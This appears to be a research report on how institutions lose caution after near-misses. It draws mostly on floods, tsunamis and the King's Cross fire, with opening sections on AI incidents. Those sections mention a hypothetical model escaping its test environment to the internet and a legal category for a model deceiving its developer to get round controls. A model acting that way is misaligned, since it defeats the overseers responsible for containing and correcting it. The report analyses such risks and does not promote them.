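# How fast institutions forget AI near-misses, and what keeps the memory alive

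## What it means for an institution to forget a near-miss

Institutional forgetting is the gradual loss of the caution that an organisation or the public gains after an accident or near-miss. Researchers have measured it best after floods and traced it in spaceflight, aviation and nuclear power. AI near-misses are the newest case, and almost nobody has yet measured how quickly AI companies, regulators, investors and the public lose their caution after one.

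A fire on the London Underground shows the pattern on a small scale. The Underground banned smoking in 1984/85, but Britain's rail regulator, ORR (2017), describes the ban as "laxly policed". On 18 November 1987 a lit match fell on a wooden escalator at King's Cross station and started a fire that killed 31 people and injured 100 more. Investigators found burn marks on other wooden escalators, where fires had repeatedly started, smouldered and gone out by themselves. RSSB's *King’s Cross 1987*, a retelling by the rail industry's safety body, adds that the King's Cross escalator had a water fog system which most staff had never used or seen a colleague use.

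In this report, institutional memory means what an organisation or a public still acts on from a past event. By that definition, the Underground had lost much of its memory of the smoking hazard by 1987, even if every member of staff could have recited the ban.

### Near-misses and incidents

An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or escaped its intended limits. A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused none, or far less than it could have. If an AI model under test breaks out of its sealed environment and reaches the internet but does nothing there, the event is an incident, because the model escaped its limits, and also a near-miss.

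Official definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near-misses count. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared them and found that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow, counts only events that led to actual harm. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" also rests mainly on actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm" events. California's law SB 53 falls between them. Most of its categories require injury or other harm, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The case of the model that got onto the internet would therefore enter some records and not others. Sidhu and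 colleagues also point out that mature high-risk industries collect near-misses systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. If nobody records a near-miss, only the people who saw it can remember it.

Risk researchers add the further condition that chance helped to avert failure, as in Dillon and Tinsley's *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). This matters because a safeguard that worked is some evidence of safety and a lucky escape is not, but people often confuse the two. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) gave people with varying expertise decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. Those who saw an earlier near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk, while those who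 saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions.

A near-miss may never make people more cautious, and may even make them bolder. This makes near-misses harder to study than accidents. When an organisation ignores an old warning, an observer has to work out whether it forgot the lesson or never learned it. The warnings that OpenAI missed before the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, raise this question.

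### Where the memory sits

Memory of an event can sit in people, in records, in rules and in equipment, and each loses it in its own way.

The people who lived through a near-miss remember it most vividly, and an institution loses that memory gradually and fairly predictably as they leave. If a firm loses a fifth of its staff every year, and veterans are as likely to leave as newcomers, about half of the witnesses will be gone in three years. Villages lose the memory as witnesses die. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, suspect that this is why Czech settlements gradually moved back towards the water within two generations of a great flood.

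Records outlast their authors, but they may achieve little unless somebody reads them. Most US communities, for example, have decades of flood history on file, towns must display their flood maps in public, and the law entitles a new homeowner to a copy. Another flood adds very little statistical information to that history. Yet Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, found that purchases of flood insurance jump after a flood, which would be unlikely if homeowners had already been using the records.

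Rules are useful because staff can follow them without knowing about the incident that prompted them. They are lost when a supervisor allows an exception and enforcement then lapses. The text may stay posted throughout, so an outside auditor who reads the rulebook will find nothing wrong.

Equipment depends least on people remembering. After King's Cross, the Underground enforced its smoking ban at once and more slowly replaced its wooden escalators with metal ones, which resist fire whether or not anybody remembers 1987. But an engineer can lose the lesson all at once by replacing equipment without knowing what it was for, and equipment can become useless while still installed, like the water fog system. In an AI company, the equipment is largely software. Sidhu and colleagues describe classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs in real time, and slower monitors that review the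 logs afterward. Such software is replaced much more often than escalators are, and a safeguard fitted to one model has to be fitted again to the next.

Much of safety management consists of moving lessons from one of these places to another. *Understanding Organizational Memory*, a research overview, cites a 1990 suggestion by Argote, Beckman and Epple that using organisational memory well can protect an organisation from some effects of losing staff.

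### What can be measured

Researchers cannot observe institutional memory directly, so they use four kinds of trace. They measure attention through news stories, web searches and social media posts, and stated worry through polls. They measure behaviour by what people buy, build or refuse to do, and performance by accident rates.

After a flood, public attention, insurance coverage and caution about where to build need not fade at the same speed. Attention shifts easily, and Gallagher found some evidence that big national stories crowd flood news off local television. Flood insurance in the United States comes up for renewal every year, so a household that has stopped worrying can drop it by not paying. A house built on high ground stays there for generations. Fanta and colleagues therefore looked at where people founded new settlements, since only a new site shows how much its founders feared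 the river at the time.

Accident rates are a poor measure of forgetting when disasters are rare, though they are the most tempting one to use. Before 1987, fires under London Underground escalators kept going out without killing anyone, so a count of deaths would have missed the danger. Accident rates can also stay low long after an institution has stopped being careful, if its equipment is good or it is lucky.

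Attention is the easiest of the four to measure for AI, but it is a doubtful proxy for the others. *Temporal dynamics of social media impact on flood insurance take-up* (Veigel, Kreibich and colleagues, 2026) compared social media activity with insurance purchases across US counties and found that their relationship depends on timing relative to the flood. We therefore cannot assume that a fall in headlines about an AI incident reflects a proportional fall in precautions.

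### Decay and half-life

The simplest description of fading caution treats it like radioactive decay. Let M0 be the extra caution just after an event, measured above the baseline, which is the level of caution before it. Then the extra caution left after a time t is

M(t) = M0 · exp(−μt)

where μ is the decay rate, the share of the remaining effect that disappears per unit of time. The half-life, the time in which the effect falls by half, is

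half-life = ln 2 / μ ≈ 0.693 / μ

A half-life of three years means a μ of about 0.23 per year. Half of the effect is left after three years, a quarter after six and 12.5% after nine. (Because the loss is continuous, the share lost over a full year comes out slightly below μ, at about 21%.)

The formula is a convenient assumption, and the equations of flood memory start from it. Under this assumption, the same share of the remaining extra caution disappears every year, and caution eventually returns to the baseline. Individual memory does not always fade this way. Fanta and colleagues cite research on the September 11 attacks in which people's memories became inconsistent within a year, and the forgetting curve then stayed roughly level for nine more. An institution that has built part of a lesson into its equipment may likewise lose caution quickly at first and then settle well above the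 baseline.

Studies often report when an effect stops being statistically significant, which can look like a half-life but isn't one. Gallagher found that the number of flood insurance policies per person was 9% higher in the year after a flood than in the year before it. After nine years, the difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When that happens depends on how noisy the data are as well as how fast the effect fades, so the result doesn't show that the memory lasts nine years, much less that its half-life is nine years.

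Suppose the effect starts at 9% and has a half-life of three years. If each yearly estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, the usual significance test can no longer detect the effect once it falls below about 2%, between six and seven years after the peak. Halving the standard error, say by collecting more data, keeps the effect detectable for three more years, even though memory fades at the same rate. Likewise, an effect that starts at 9% and stays detectable for nine years could have a half-life of 2.8 years if the standard error is half a point, or 5.6 years if it is one and a half points.

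When Gallagher controlled for national rather than state-by-state yearly changes, the estimated jump in the year of the flood was about two percentage points larger, but the effect was detectable for one year fewer because the standard errors also grew. A half-life therefore has to be calculated from the sizes of the yearly estimates, not their statistical significance. For AI, where events are few and data are thin, an effect may become undetectable within months while most of it remains.

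### When falling caution is not forgetting

Caution can decline along just such a curve for other reasons, some of them perfectly sensible.

One is updating. If nothing further happens for years, a reasonable person lowers their estimate of the danger, and has forgotten nothing. Gallagher tested this explanation with a standard model of learning. A homeowner who has seen S floods in t years puts the chance of a flood next year at

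(S + α) / (t + α + β)

where α and β express the belief they started with. Take α = 1 and β = 9, which gives the initial belief the weight of ten years of observation with one flood among them. After fifty years and five floods the estimate is 6/60, or 10%. A flood in the following year lifts it to 7/61, about 11.5%, and nine quiet years bring it back to 7/70, which is 10% again.

Forgetting enters the model as a weight, δ, by which every past observation shrinks each year. A flood nine years ago then counts as δ multiplied by itself nine times. This is exponential decay taken in yearly steps, and a three-year half-life corresponds to a δ of about 0.79. With that weight even a century of records adds up to fewer than five years' worth of evidence, so each new flood looms large and then shrinks fast. The two kinds of homeowner compare as follows, if both start from an estimate of 10%:

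| Estimated chance of a flood next year | Remembers every year equally | Discounts old years (three-year half-life) |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a flood | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| After three quiet years | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| After nine quiet years | 10.0% | 7.9% |

The real insurance data look more like the right-hand column. Equal weighting predicted too small a jump and too slow a decline, and for every starting belief that fitted acceptably, the best version had a δ below 1. It follows from the last row, as Gallagher also concludes, that people who discount old floods will tend to underestimate their risk and buy too little insurance.

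The test assumes that the chance of a flood in a given place stayed constant from 1958 to 2007. The chance of an AI incident is not that stable. A year without incidents on one model is weak evidence about its more capable successor, so it gives less reason to relax than a year without a flood on the same river. But a company that has really fixed the fault behind an incident has good reason to worry less, and outsiders couldn't distinguish that from forgetting.

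People may also remember the danger and accept it. Fanta and colleagues concede that the settlers they studied may have built by the river as a deliberate trade-off, because they needed water every day and faced a great flood only once in several generations. In the later centuries, a growing population was also running short of safer land. The locations of the settlements alone can't show whether people had forgotten the floods or accepted the risk. In a modern organisation, written records sometimes can, because a decision that names the old incident and argues that the benefits outweigh the risk is a trade-off, even if a poor one. If the records of a decision never mention the incident, the organisation may have forgotten it.

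Turnover is another possible explanation for forgetting. Gallagher put average migration between US counties at 5.5% a year. At that rate, if everyone is equally likely to move, about 40% of the residents who saw a flood will have left nine years later. When he modeled homeowners as knowing only about floods during their own years in the county, the model could reproduce the spike and decline in insurance for many starting beliefs, with no discounting. The direct evidence is mixed. Insurance fell back quickly in towns with growing populations and stayed relatively flat in shrinking ones, but counties with high and low in-migration did not differ significantly. Because his data counted policies by community, he could not tell whether the people who dropped their insurance were the same people who had bought it.

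When staff who remember a near-miss leave, the institution loses that memory even though no individual has forgotten anything. Turnover and individual forgetting call for different remedies. Reminders help staff who were there and have grown careless, while newcomers need to be taught about an event they never saw. Comparing how long-serving and recent staff treat the same hazard would show which problem an organisation has.

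Safeguards can also change behaviour while people still remember the disaster. In the levee effect, a flood wall stops the small, frequent floods, so people feel safe and build more behind it. The rare flood that overtops the wall then does more damage than it would have done on emptier land. Risk compensation is the more general tendency to take extra risks because a safeguard makes people feel safer. For example, a driver with better brakes might follow the car in front more closely, which cancels some of the added safety.

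## Villages after floods and coasts after tsunamis

The longest record of how people behave after a disaster comes from the Czech lands. Fanta and colleagues compared the sites of 1,293 towns and villages with the dates of seven extreme floods on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. The floods came in 1118, 1342, 1432, 1501, 1655, 1784 and 1845. All but the 1501 flood rank as worse than a hundred-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any given year.

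### Czech villages above the water

For each flood, the team compared settlements founded in the generation before it with those founded in the two generations after it, counting a generation as 25 years. They measured each settlement's height above the normal level of the nearest river or stream. New settlements stood higher on average in the first generation after a flood than in the generation before it, but by the second generation they were back at about the earlier height. A curve that rises and then falls fitted the data better than a straight line (p = 0.015), and heights showed no further change in the third and fourth generations.

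The team also scattered imaginary settlements at random over still-empty land, 99 times for each period. Real settlements nearly always lay lower than the imaginary ones. People preferred to live near water both before and after floods, and a flood only weakened that preference for a while.

Periods of 25 years are too coarse to yield a half-life directly, but they allow a rough estimate. Suppose that extra caution decays exponentially, and that the average extra height in the second generation was a quarter of the average in the first. The extra height then halved twice in 25 years, so its half-life was about twelve years. If less remained, the half-life was shorter. The quarter is an assumption, since Fanta and colleagues report only that heights fell to values comparable with those before the flood.

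The estimate also assumes that the floods caused the rise, which is the study's weakest point. The team used the rest of the Czech Republic as a control region. If people were reacting to floods on the Vltava, new villages should have moved uphill more in the Vltava basin than elsewhere. But the rise was much larger in the control region, where villages had started out lower. The team argues that many of these floods struck Central Europe as a whole, including large parts of the control region. That is plausible, but it leaves the team without a control, and so without a way to separate fear of floods from anything else that pushed new villages uphill in the same decades.

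The pattern combines seven floods over seven centuries, which makes coincidence somewhat less likely because it would have to repeat. But most of the settlements date from the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, so most of the evidence comes from the last three floods.

The team's other measure was the share of new settlements inside the hundred-year flood zone. It reflects flood risk more directly, because a village can stand a few metres higher and still flood. This share did not differ significantly before and after floods (p = 0.505), although Fanta and colleagues write in their conclusion that the floods had a significant effect on both measures. They did find that the shares before and after floods followed different trends. From the third flood on, the share before each flood rose, while the share after each flood stayed level or fell slightly.

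The flood-zone test may have been too small. Only 252 settlements lay in valleys with a mapped flood zone. If 10 to 15% of them stood inside the zone, roughly the share in the later centuries, the comparison depends on 25 to 38 villages spread over seven floods.

Fanta and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two measures. Settlers probably knew they should build higher but did not know where the flood zone ended, because hardly anyone recorded its edges systematically before the twentieth century. On this reading, people stayed wary of the river for a generation without knowing where it was safe to build. They may also have returned to the river because they needed water and safe land was scarce.

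### Living and handed-down memory

To explain why caution faded, Fanta and colleagues distinguish living memory, which people get from someone who was there, from distant memory, which survives in chronicles and textbooks. They conclude that only living memory changes where people build.

However, their data do not include the witnesses. Someone aged 20 at the time of a flood would have been 45 when the second generation began, so caution seems to have faded while a fair number of witnesses were still alive. Perhaps the witnesses no longer chose the sites. The authors give other reasons why a warning might weaken before it reaches the next generation. Old people pass it on imperfectly after so many years, the young may find it ridiculous or dull, and hearing about a flood arouses less emotion than living through one.

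Surveys from Japan show more directly how far back family memory reaches. The Sanriku coast, in the north-east of the main island, suffered great tsunamis in 1896, 1933 and 2011. For *Tsunami Disaster Tradition before the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, Sato and Imamura (2020) asked survivors in two neighbouring cities, Rikuzentakata and Kesennuma, how they had known of the earlier tsunamis before 2011. The most common answer was their parents for the 1933 tsunami and the mass media for the 1896 one. Sato and Imamura put the limit of family tradition at three generations. Even within that limit, only 40 to 50% of respondents in Rikuzentakata and 20 to 40% in Kesennuma had known of the earlier tsunamis.

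In a small community, living memory can depend on one person. For *Sustainable flood memory* (2017), Garde-Hansen, McEwen and colleagues interviewed 65 residents of four communities in England's lower Severn valley after the floods of 2007. In one village, a single farmer was the only resident who had lived through the great flood of 1947, and he also kept the documents about it. Younger people were hard to recruit for the study. Some residents who had been through the 2007 flood preferred not to dwell on it, which people there called "flood fatigue". The interviewees were mostly people keen to talk about floods, so the study probably overstates how much these communities remembered.

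### Moving uphill and coming back

Sanriku is a better place than the Czech villages to test why people return to danger, because researchers could ask them. The tsunami of 1896 killed 21,959 people there, and the one of 1933 killed 3,064. *Transition of Housing Location in the Damaged Coastal Areas* (Murao and Isoyama, 2012) traces what 53 coastal districts in Iwate prefecture did between the two. Nine rebuilt where they were, ten moved to higher ground and stayed, and eleven moved uphill but had returned by 1933. What happened to the other 23 is unknown. So about half of the districts known to have moved had returned within 37 years. People returned because the walk to the boats was long, drinking water was scarce on higher ground, and transport was poor.

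Staying uphill reduced the damage. Of the eight districts that did so and have usable figures, seven lost a far smaller share of their buildings in 1933 than in 1896. Six of the districts on low ground again lost more than 60%. The 1933 waves were lower along the whole Iwate coast, which would have reduced the damage everywhere but does not explain the difference between the two groups.

After the 1933 tsunami the government took over relocation, and 45 of the 53 districts moved to sites it had designated on higher land. Murao and Isoyama used aerial photographs to count the buildings that later stood in the zone the tsunami had damaged.

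| District | 1948 | 1977 | 2010 | Share of all buildings, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taro | 869 | 1,079 | 1,209 | 63.7% |
| Ryoishi | 49 | 154 | 171 | 43.5% |
| Katagishi | 10 | 30 | 79 | 23.7% |
| Koshirahama | 30 | 87 | 102 | 23.5% |
| Hongo | 1 | 30 | 54 | 16.6% |
| Kerobe | 2 | 15 | 25 | 18.4% |
| Urahama | 28 | 39 | 66 | 7.2% |

Taro is a special case because its planners chose to keep the town where it was and protect it with seawalls. In the other six districts together, the count rose from 120 in 1948 to 355 in 1977 and 497 in 2010. More than 60% of that growth came before 1977, when many people who had lived through the 1933 tsunami were still alive, so the death of witnesses cannot be the main reason for it.

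Murao and Isoyama interviewed 100 households in the seven districts in December 2010 and January 2011, weeks before the next great tsunami. Most had inherited their land. Of the 27 respondents who had chosen to move to the coast, 19 said they had known of the tsunami risk at the time, and 11 of those 19 had taken the seawalls into account. Some would not have moved there without the walls. They knew of the danger but thought the walls had dealt with it, which is the levee effect, so they would have learned nothing new from being reminded of 1933.

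### The tsunami stones

Memorialisation means using a monument, story, ceremony or lesson to tell people about an event they did not live through. Few places have tried as hard to do this as Sanriku. In *現在と過去を架橋する津波モニュメント* (2024), Metoki, a curator at the prefectural museum, counts 275 tsunami monuments in Iwate alone. Some commemorate the dead and others carry warnings.

The famous tsunami stone stands at Aneyoshi, a hamlet in the city of Miyako. Its inscription forbids building houses below that point. The residents obeyed, and their houses survived in 2011. *Regional Characteristics of Tsunami Height in Iwate*, by Yanagawa, Sakai and Koshino, gives the height the water reached there as 38.9 metres. One hamlet's experience cannot show what effect such stones have in general.

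Kashima, Sato and Imamura, in *東日本大震災における津波伝承知の減災効果*, compared death rates in town sections with and without tsunami stones, using the sections that the 2011 tsunami flooded in Iwate, Miyagi and Fukushima prefectures. In Iwate the difference was not significant. In Miyagi, sections with stones had a significantly higher death rate (p = 0.003). The researchers then ran a regression of the death rate on the maximum height of the wave, the number of stones, and whether the section had a place name that recalled a tsunami, and found that only the height of the wave mattered.

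The stones are unlikely to have caused any deaths. People put them up where earlier tsunamis had struck, and tsunamis strike the same places again. For the same reason, the comparison by Kashima and colleagues could miss a real benefit. Ushiyama, Honma and colleagues, in *Relationship between Primary Causes and Rate of Victim*, found that death rates in Sanriku also depended on how deep the water was, how soon it arrived and how high the land lay. Kashima and colleagues controlled for none of these, so their failure to find that stones saved lives does not show that the stones saved none.

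A simpler reason to expect little from the stones is that most people had not read them. Rikuzentakata had 24 stones before 2011. Hirakawa, Sato and Imamura (2016), in *津波碑の存在認識に関する基礎研究*, showed residents photographs and a map, and 35% recognised at least one as a tsunami stone. Large stones were about twice as well known as narrow pillars, and stones beside main roads were also relatively well known. Most of those who knew a stone had never been involved with it. Sato, Hirakawa and colleagues (2017), in *Awareness and Recognition for Tsunami Monument*, add that fewer than 40% of those who knew of the stones knew what the inscriptions said. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one resident in seven knew the message of any stone.

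Saito and Hiroi's *The Effect of Tsunami Monument on People's Disaster Awareness* reports similar results from the south of the country, where people expect a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough. It found that stones there were a poor source of information and unlikely to prompt any concrete action.

Memorial stones in Taro did not stop people from building where a tsunami had struck. Abe, Arai and colleagues (2016), in *Memorial stones of the 1896 and the 1933 Sanriku Earthquake Tsunamis*, found ten stones there from the 1896 disaster and nine from the 1933 one. By 2010 nearly two thirds of Taro's buildings stood in the zone that the 1933 tsunami had damaged. In *津波碑は生き続けているか*, Kitahara, Uhana and Ohmura found that many of the stones in Miyagi were on low ground and were carried off by the 2011 tsunami.

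### Family talk, drills and lessons

Sato and Imamura also used their surveys to test other ways of passing on a warning. In Rikuzentakata, where 357 households replied, survivors whose families often talked about disasters had twice the odds of having evacuated in 2011, and those who knew about the 1933 tsunami had 2.6 times the odds. Knowing about the stones or the 1896 tsunami, checking the hazard map and taking part in disaster drills did not help predict evacuation.

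The evidence is suggestive at best. The model classified only 61% of respondents correctly. Fewer than a quarter of the households replied, more than five years after the event, and by then people who had fled may have remembered more family talk than there was. The survey also missed the people who died, whose habits matter most here.

The result did not appear in Kesennuma either. Among the 981 households that replied there, neither family talk nor knowledge of any past tsunami predicted how soon people left. The best predictors were a sense of danger during the shaking, having imagined before 2011 that a tsunami could happen, and hearing the official estimate of the wave's height. Sato and Imamura suspect that too few people in Kesennuma knew about the old tsunamis for an effect to show. They also measured whether people evacuated in Rikuzentakata but how soon they left in Kesennuma, so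 the two results may not conflict.

Drills did not predict evacuation in either city, and disaster classes and lectures did not predict it in Kesennuma. These results are weak evidence about school drills, because the respondents were mostly adults reporting their own habits. A child whose teacher leads the class uphill does not have to remember or decide anything, and a household survey cannot measure that. Schools may matter for the stones as well. Hirakawa and colleagues found that about 60% of the locals who knew a stone had learned what it was by the end of their teens, and they conclude that young children who can't yet read the inscription need someone to explain it.

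### Simeulue's story of the smong

On Simeulue, an island off Sumatra, people acted on a warning that was 97 years old. An earthquake and tsunami devastated the island in January 1907. The islanders already had a word for a tsunami, *smong*, but apparently no advice about what to do when one came. Sutton, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Sustaining a Transformative Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy*, describe how survivors added that advice in a story. The short version is that in 1907 there was a big earthquake, then a smong, and nearly everyone died, so if there is a big earthquake and the sea goes out, people should run to the mountain without waiting.

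On 26 December 2004 a magnitude 9.2 earthquake struck less than 50 kilometres from Simeulue. People ran for the hills within minutes, though a few, usually young men, first went to check whether the sea had gone out. McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, in *Smong*, put the island's deaths from this tsunami and a second one in March 2005 at seven. Gaillard, Clavé and colleagues (2008), in *Ethnic groups’ response to the 26 December 2004 earthquake and tsunami*, give 44, or about one in 1,800 of the island's population, compared with about 170,000 deaths among the Acehnese and Minangkabau at the northern tip of Sumatra.

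Geography explains part of that contrast. In the south of Simeulue, where most people live, the waves averaged about three metres, and steep hills stand close behind the villages. Those waves still destroyed whole villages, and in a later survey by ADRC, an Asian centre for disaster reduction, 329 of 500 homes on the island stood within 100 metres of the sea. The best evidence is from Langi in the north, where nobody died even though waves of more than ten metres demolished the village. They arrived less than ten minutes after the shaking stopped, too soon for any official warning.

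Banda Aceh, on the mainland, is a rough comparison. It also had its own word for a tsunami, *ie beuna*, but no story that told people what to do. A student from Simeulue was standing on a bridge there when the earthquake came and the water drew back. He shouted "Smong! Run!" and the people around him looked at him as if he were mad (PreventionWeb, 2018). Daly, Sieh and colleagues (2019) report in *Archaeological evidence that a late 14th-century tsunami devastated the coast* that a tsunami had wrecked parts of the same coast some six centuries earlier. That disaster had left no usable warning in the region.

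When Sutton and colleagues interviewed 58 people on Simeulue in 2016 and 2017, 60% said they had learned the story from their grandmothers. Small children heard it as a lullaby, older children as a tale, and adults in *nandong*, mournful songs that people perform at weddings and in everyday village life. One man's grandmother told it every Thursday evening when the family gathered to read the Koran. He had found it boring, but after the earthquake he prayed for her forgiveness.

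Sutton and colleagues list six features behind the story's success: children trusted the teller, heard it early, heard it often, always heard the same message, met it in several forms, and felt the fear in it. The list is a reasonable account of what the islanders remember, but the study could not test whether these features caused the success, because they all occurred together on one island and everyone interviewed had survived. The United Nations had also given the islanders an award for the story in 2005, so it was already famous by the time of the interviews, which may have coloured what people recalled about their childhoods.

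Simeulue had another advantage that few institutions share. Strong earthquakes are common there, and islanders head uphill after a long one every two or three years, so they regularly practice what they learned from the story. Nearly all of these evacuations have been false alarms, but islanders have kept making them, perhaps because the hills are close and running up them takes little effort.

### Instruction, place and repetition

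On Simeulue, a story that most of the population knew, and that told them exactly what to do, very probably saved many lives. Nobody has shown that memorial stones in general do the same, and for family talk there is one weak positive result and one null result. This evidence is too narrow to establish that memorials save lives, though people tell the stories of Aneyoshi and Simeulue as proof that they do.

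The successes differ from the failures most clearly in having a specific instruction. Over the years the islanders of Simeulue muddled the facts of 1907, and Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* notes that they merged two earthquakes into one. This did no harm, because the instruction stayed intact. Stories from Central Sulawesi, also in Indonesia, lacked such an instruction. *Disaster risk, disaster resilience and traditional cultures as collective memory* retells one in which a hero's dog fights a giant eel. The legend may preserve the memory of a bay running dry, but a listener would learn from it only that something enormous once happened, not when to run.

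A specific instruction can also be wrong. In 1896 the earthquake off Sanriku shook the ground so weakly that few people were alarmed. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *明治三陸地震津波災害の教訓と総合的津波対策への示唆*, cites a report from the time that many people who had experienced tsunamis died because they trusted what the last one had taught them. The Cabinet Office also warns against the common belief that the sea always draws back first. The smong story depends on both a violent earthquake and a retreating sea, so it would have been little help on the Sanriku coast in 1896.

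Tying the lesson to a place leaves people with less to judge. A resident of Aneyoshi only has to check whether a plot lies above or below the stone, not estimate how large the next wave will be. Elsewhere, this works only if the stone stands where the water won't reach. Tabata, Sato and Imamura (2019) report in *高知県と岩手県における津波碑の比較分析* that 63.6% of 176 stones in Iwate stand where the tsunamis of 1896, 1933 and 2011 did not reach. In Kochi, on the Nankai coast, only 22% of 41 stones stand beyond the reach of the largest tsunami that planners expect there, so someone who ran to one of the others and stopped could drown.

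The effect of repetition is harder to judge, because repetition depends on people caring enough to continue. Tabata and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which Iwate communities that held a yearly service at their memorial stone tended to have no deaths in 2011. That survey started from places with no deaths and looked for what they shared, which easily turns up coincidences. Being close-knit might also lead a village both to hold the services and to help its old people up the hill. Still, the finding is consistent with the Simeulue case and with Fanta and colleagues' conclusion that a warning fades unless something renews it about once a generation.

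People seem to return to tsunami monuments out of grief rather than because of warnings. Over five days in August 2023, during the festival when Japanese families honour their dead, Metoki checked Iwate's monuments for offerings and other signs of care. About a fifth had them, and most of those were memorials to the victims.

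## Flood insurance in the United States after a flood

The Czech record shows caution only when somebody founds a village, but American households decide every year whether to pay for flood insurance, and the federal government has nationwide records of those decisions. Ordinary home insurance in the United States excludes flood damage, so a household that wants cover must buy a separate policy, usually through the National Flood Insurance Program, which the government created in 1968.

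Price changes are unlikely to explain why purchases jump after a flood and then fall. The government sets the program's rates nationally for about ten types of flood zone, and a flood does not change those rates. From 1996 to 2005, average rates rose by only 0.61% a year after inflation for houses built after 1975, and by 1.49% for older ones.

Insurance is still an imperfect measure of how much people fear floods. Premiums are 30 to 40% higher than the damage the program expects to pay for, and some households that fear floods can't afford them. Others come to see the policy as a bad investment. Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, notes that many owners cancel after several years without a claim. They may fear floods as much as ever but resent paying for a policy they haven't used.

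### Flooded towns and dry ones

Gallagher matched the program's records for 1990 to 2007, about 27 million annual policies, to 643 floods that the president declared disasters. A declaration covers whole counties, so he counted a town as hit only if federal aid paid for damage to public property there. The median county had three such floods in the period.

His method, an event study, lines towns up by the number of years before or after their own floods. In simplified notation, he estimated

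ln(policies per person) = Σ β(τ) · W(τ) + town effect + state-and-year effect + error

where W(τ) is 1 if the town flooded τ years ago and 0 otherwise, and a negative τ means a flood still to come. Each β(τ) is then roughly the percentage difference in insurance from the year before a flood. Hazlehurst in Georgia flooded in 1991 and 2004, so its figures for 2000 help to estimate both the ninth year after a flood and the fourth year before one. The town effect absorbs whatever is permanent about a place, such as how much of it lies beside a river. The state-and-year effect absorbs anything that moved insurance across the state that year. The remaining differences measure the effect of a flood, provided that chance decides which year a town floods.

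Insurance showed no trend in the years before a flood, as expected if the timing was chance. It was up by 8% in the year of the flood, peaked at 9%, and then declined steadily. These are relative changes, so a town with 1,000 policies would have about 1,090 at the peak.

A second flood in the same town produced the same jump and decline in insurance. This makes it less likely that people dropped their insurance because the town had built defences after the first flood. The country had also finished most of its large flood works by 1980. Expensive and inexpensive floods had nearly the same effect, so people seem to have reacted to the flood itself rather than its cost.

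The effect may last longer than the nine years for which Gallagher could detect it. His analysis of 1990 to 2007 ignores earlier floods, so it could count a town still reacting to a 1988 flood as unaffected. Gallagher also analyzed 1980 to 2007, using flood records from as early as 1958. When he left the floods before 1980 out of this longer analysis, the estimated effects shrank by one or two percentage points and stopped being significant sooner. The American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016) describes the effect in the longer data as fading over 15 years. The longer data are cruder, however, because they treat every town in a declared county as flooded.

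### Television and newcomers

Gallagher used American television markets to separate the effect of seeing a flood on the news from the effect of living near it. Each market is a fixed group of counties, and some are huge. The Minneapolis market stretches more than 400 miles, from the Iowa border almost to Canada.

In the year of a flood, flood insurance take-up rose by 7.9% in flooded counties and by 3.1% in places that did not flood but shared a television market with them. The increase in the places that did not flood stayed between 2.8% and 3.6% for five years and was detectable for six. Once Gallagher accounted for television, distance from the flood made little difference, except in counties right next to the flooded ones. Local stations in markets with a flood carried more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Take-up also rose more when the flood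 covered a larger share of the market.

People did not seem to consider whether the distant flood was relevant to them, since they bought no more insurance when it struck the county whose flood history most resembled their own than when it struck other counties. Advertising could account for part of the television effect, because the program pays private insurers for each policy they sell, and a local sales campaign would reach the same viewers as the news. Whether news or advertising prompted them, people responded to a flood that had not hit them, and their response hardly weakened for five years.

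It is less clear whether newcomers explain the drop in insurance. Insurance fell back quickly only in growing towns, which suggests that they do, because if long-standing residents had forgotten the flood, it should have fallen in shrinking towns too. But there was no clear difference between counties with many arrivals and counties with few, and arrivals measure newcomers more directly than growth does.

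Population growth alone would dilute the effect too slowly to explain the decline that Gallagher found. If a town grew by 3% a year and its new residents were as likely to buy flood insurance as residents had been before the flood, about three quarters of the rise in policies per person would remain after nine years. To produce that decline, newcomers would also have to replace people who had seen the flood. Gallagher found no sign that floods themselves made people move away.

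### How much an old flood should count

Gallagher's learning model shows how long the effect of a flood should last if people forget nothing. The table compares two towns with the same history of five floods in fifty years, where homeowners put the chance of a flood next year at 10%. One town floods the following year and the other does not, and then both stay dry. The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimate is in the town that flooded. Both kinds of homeowner start with the same belief, which counts as much as ten years of observation.

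| Gap between the two towns | Every year counts equally | Old years count less (three-year half-life) |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the flood | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| Three years later | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Nine years later | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Homeowners with full memory (full Bayesian updating) react only slightly to the new flood because they already know about five others, but they keep counting it. Quiet years lower the estimates in both towns, so the gap between the estimates would take 61 years to halve. Homeowners who discount the past react four times as strongly, but most of the gap closes within nine years.

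Gallagher's simulations use the real flood records and show a smaller contrast. According to the American Economic Association, if people had fully remembered past floods, insurance would have stayed above its old level for about 15 years longer than the data show.

The model with discounting fits the data better, but it does not explain why people discount old floods. They may wrongly believe that an old flood is weak evidence of the present risk, they may have forgotten it, or they may think that looking up the history is not worth the effort. Gallagher adds that people may be judging the danger by how easily an example comes to mind (availability bias) rather than learning in the way the model describes.

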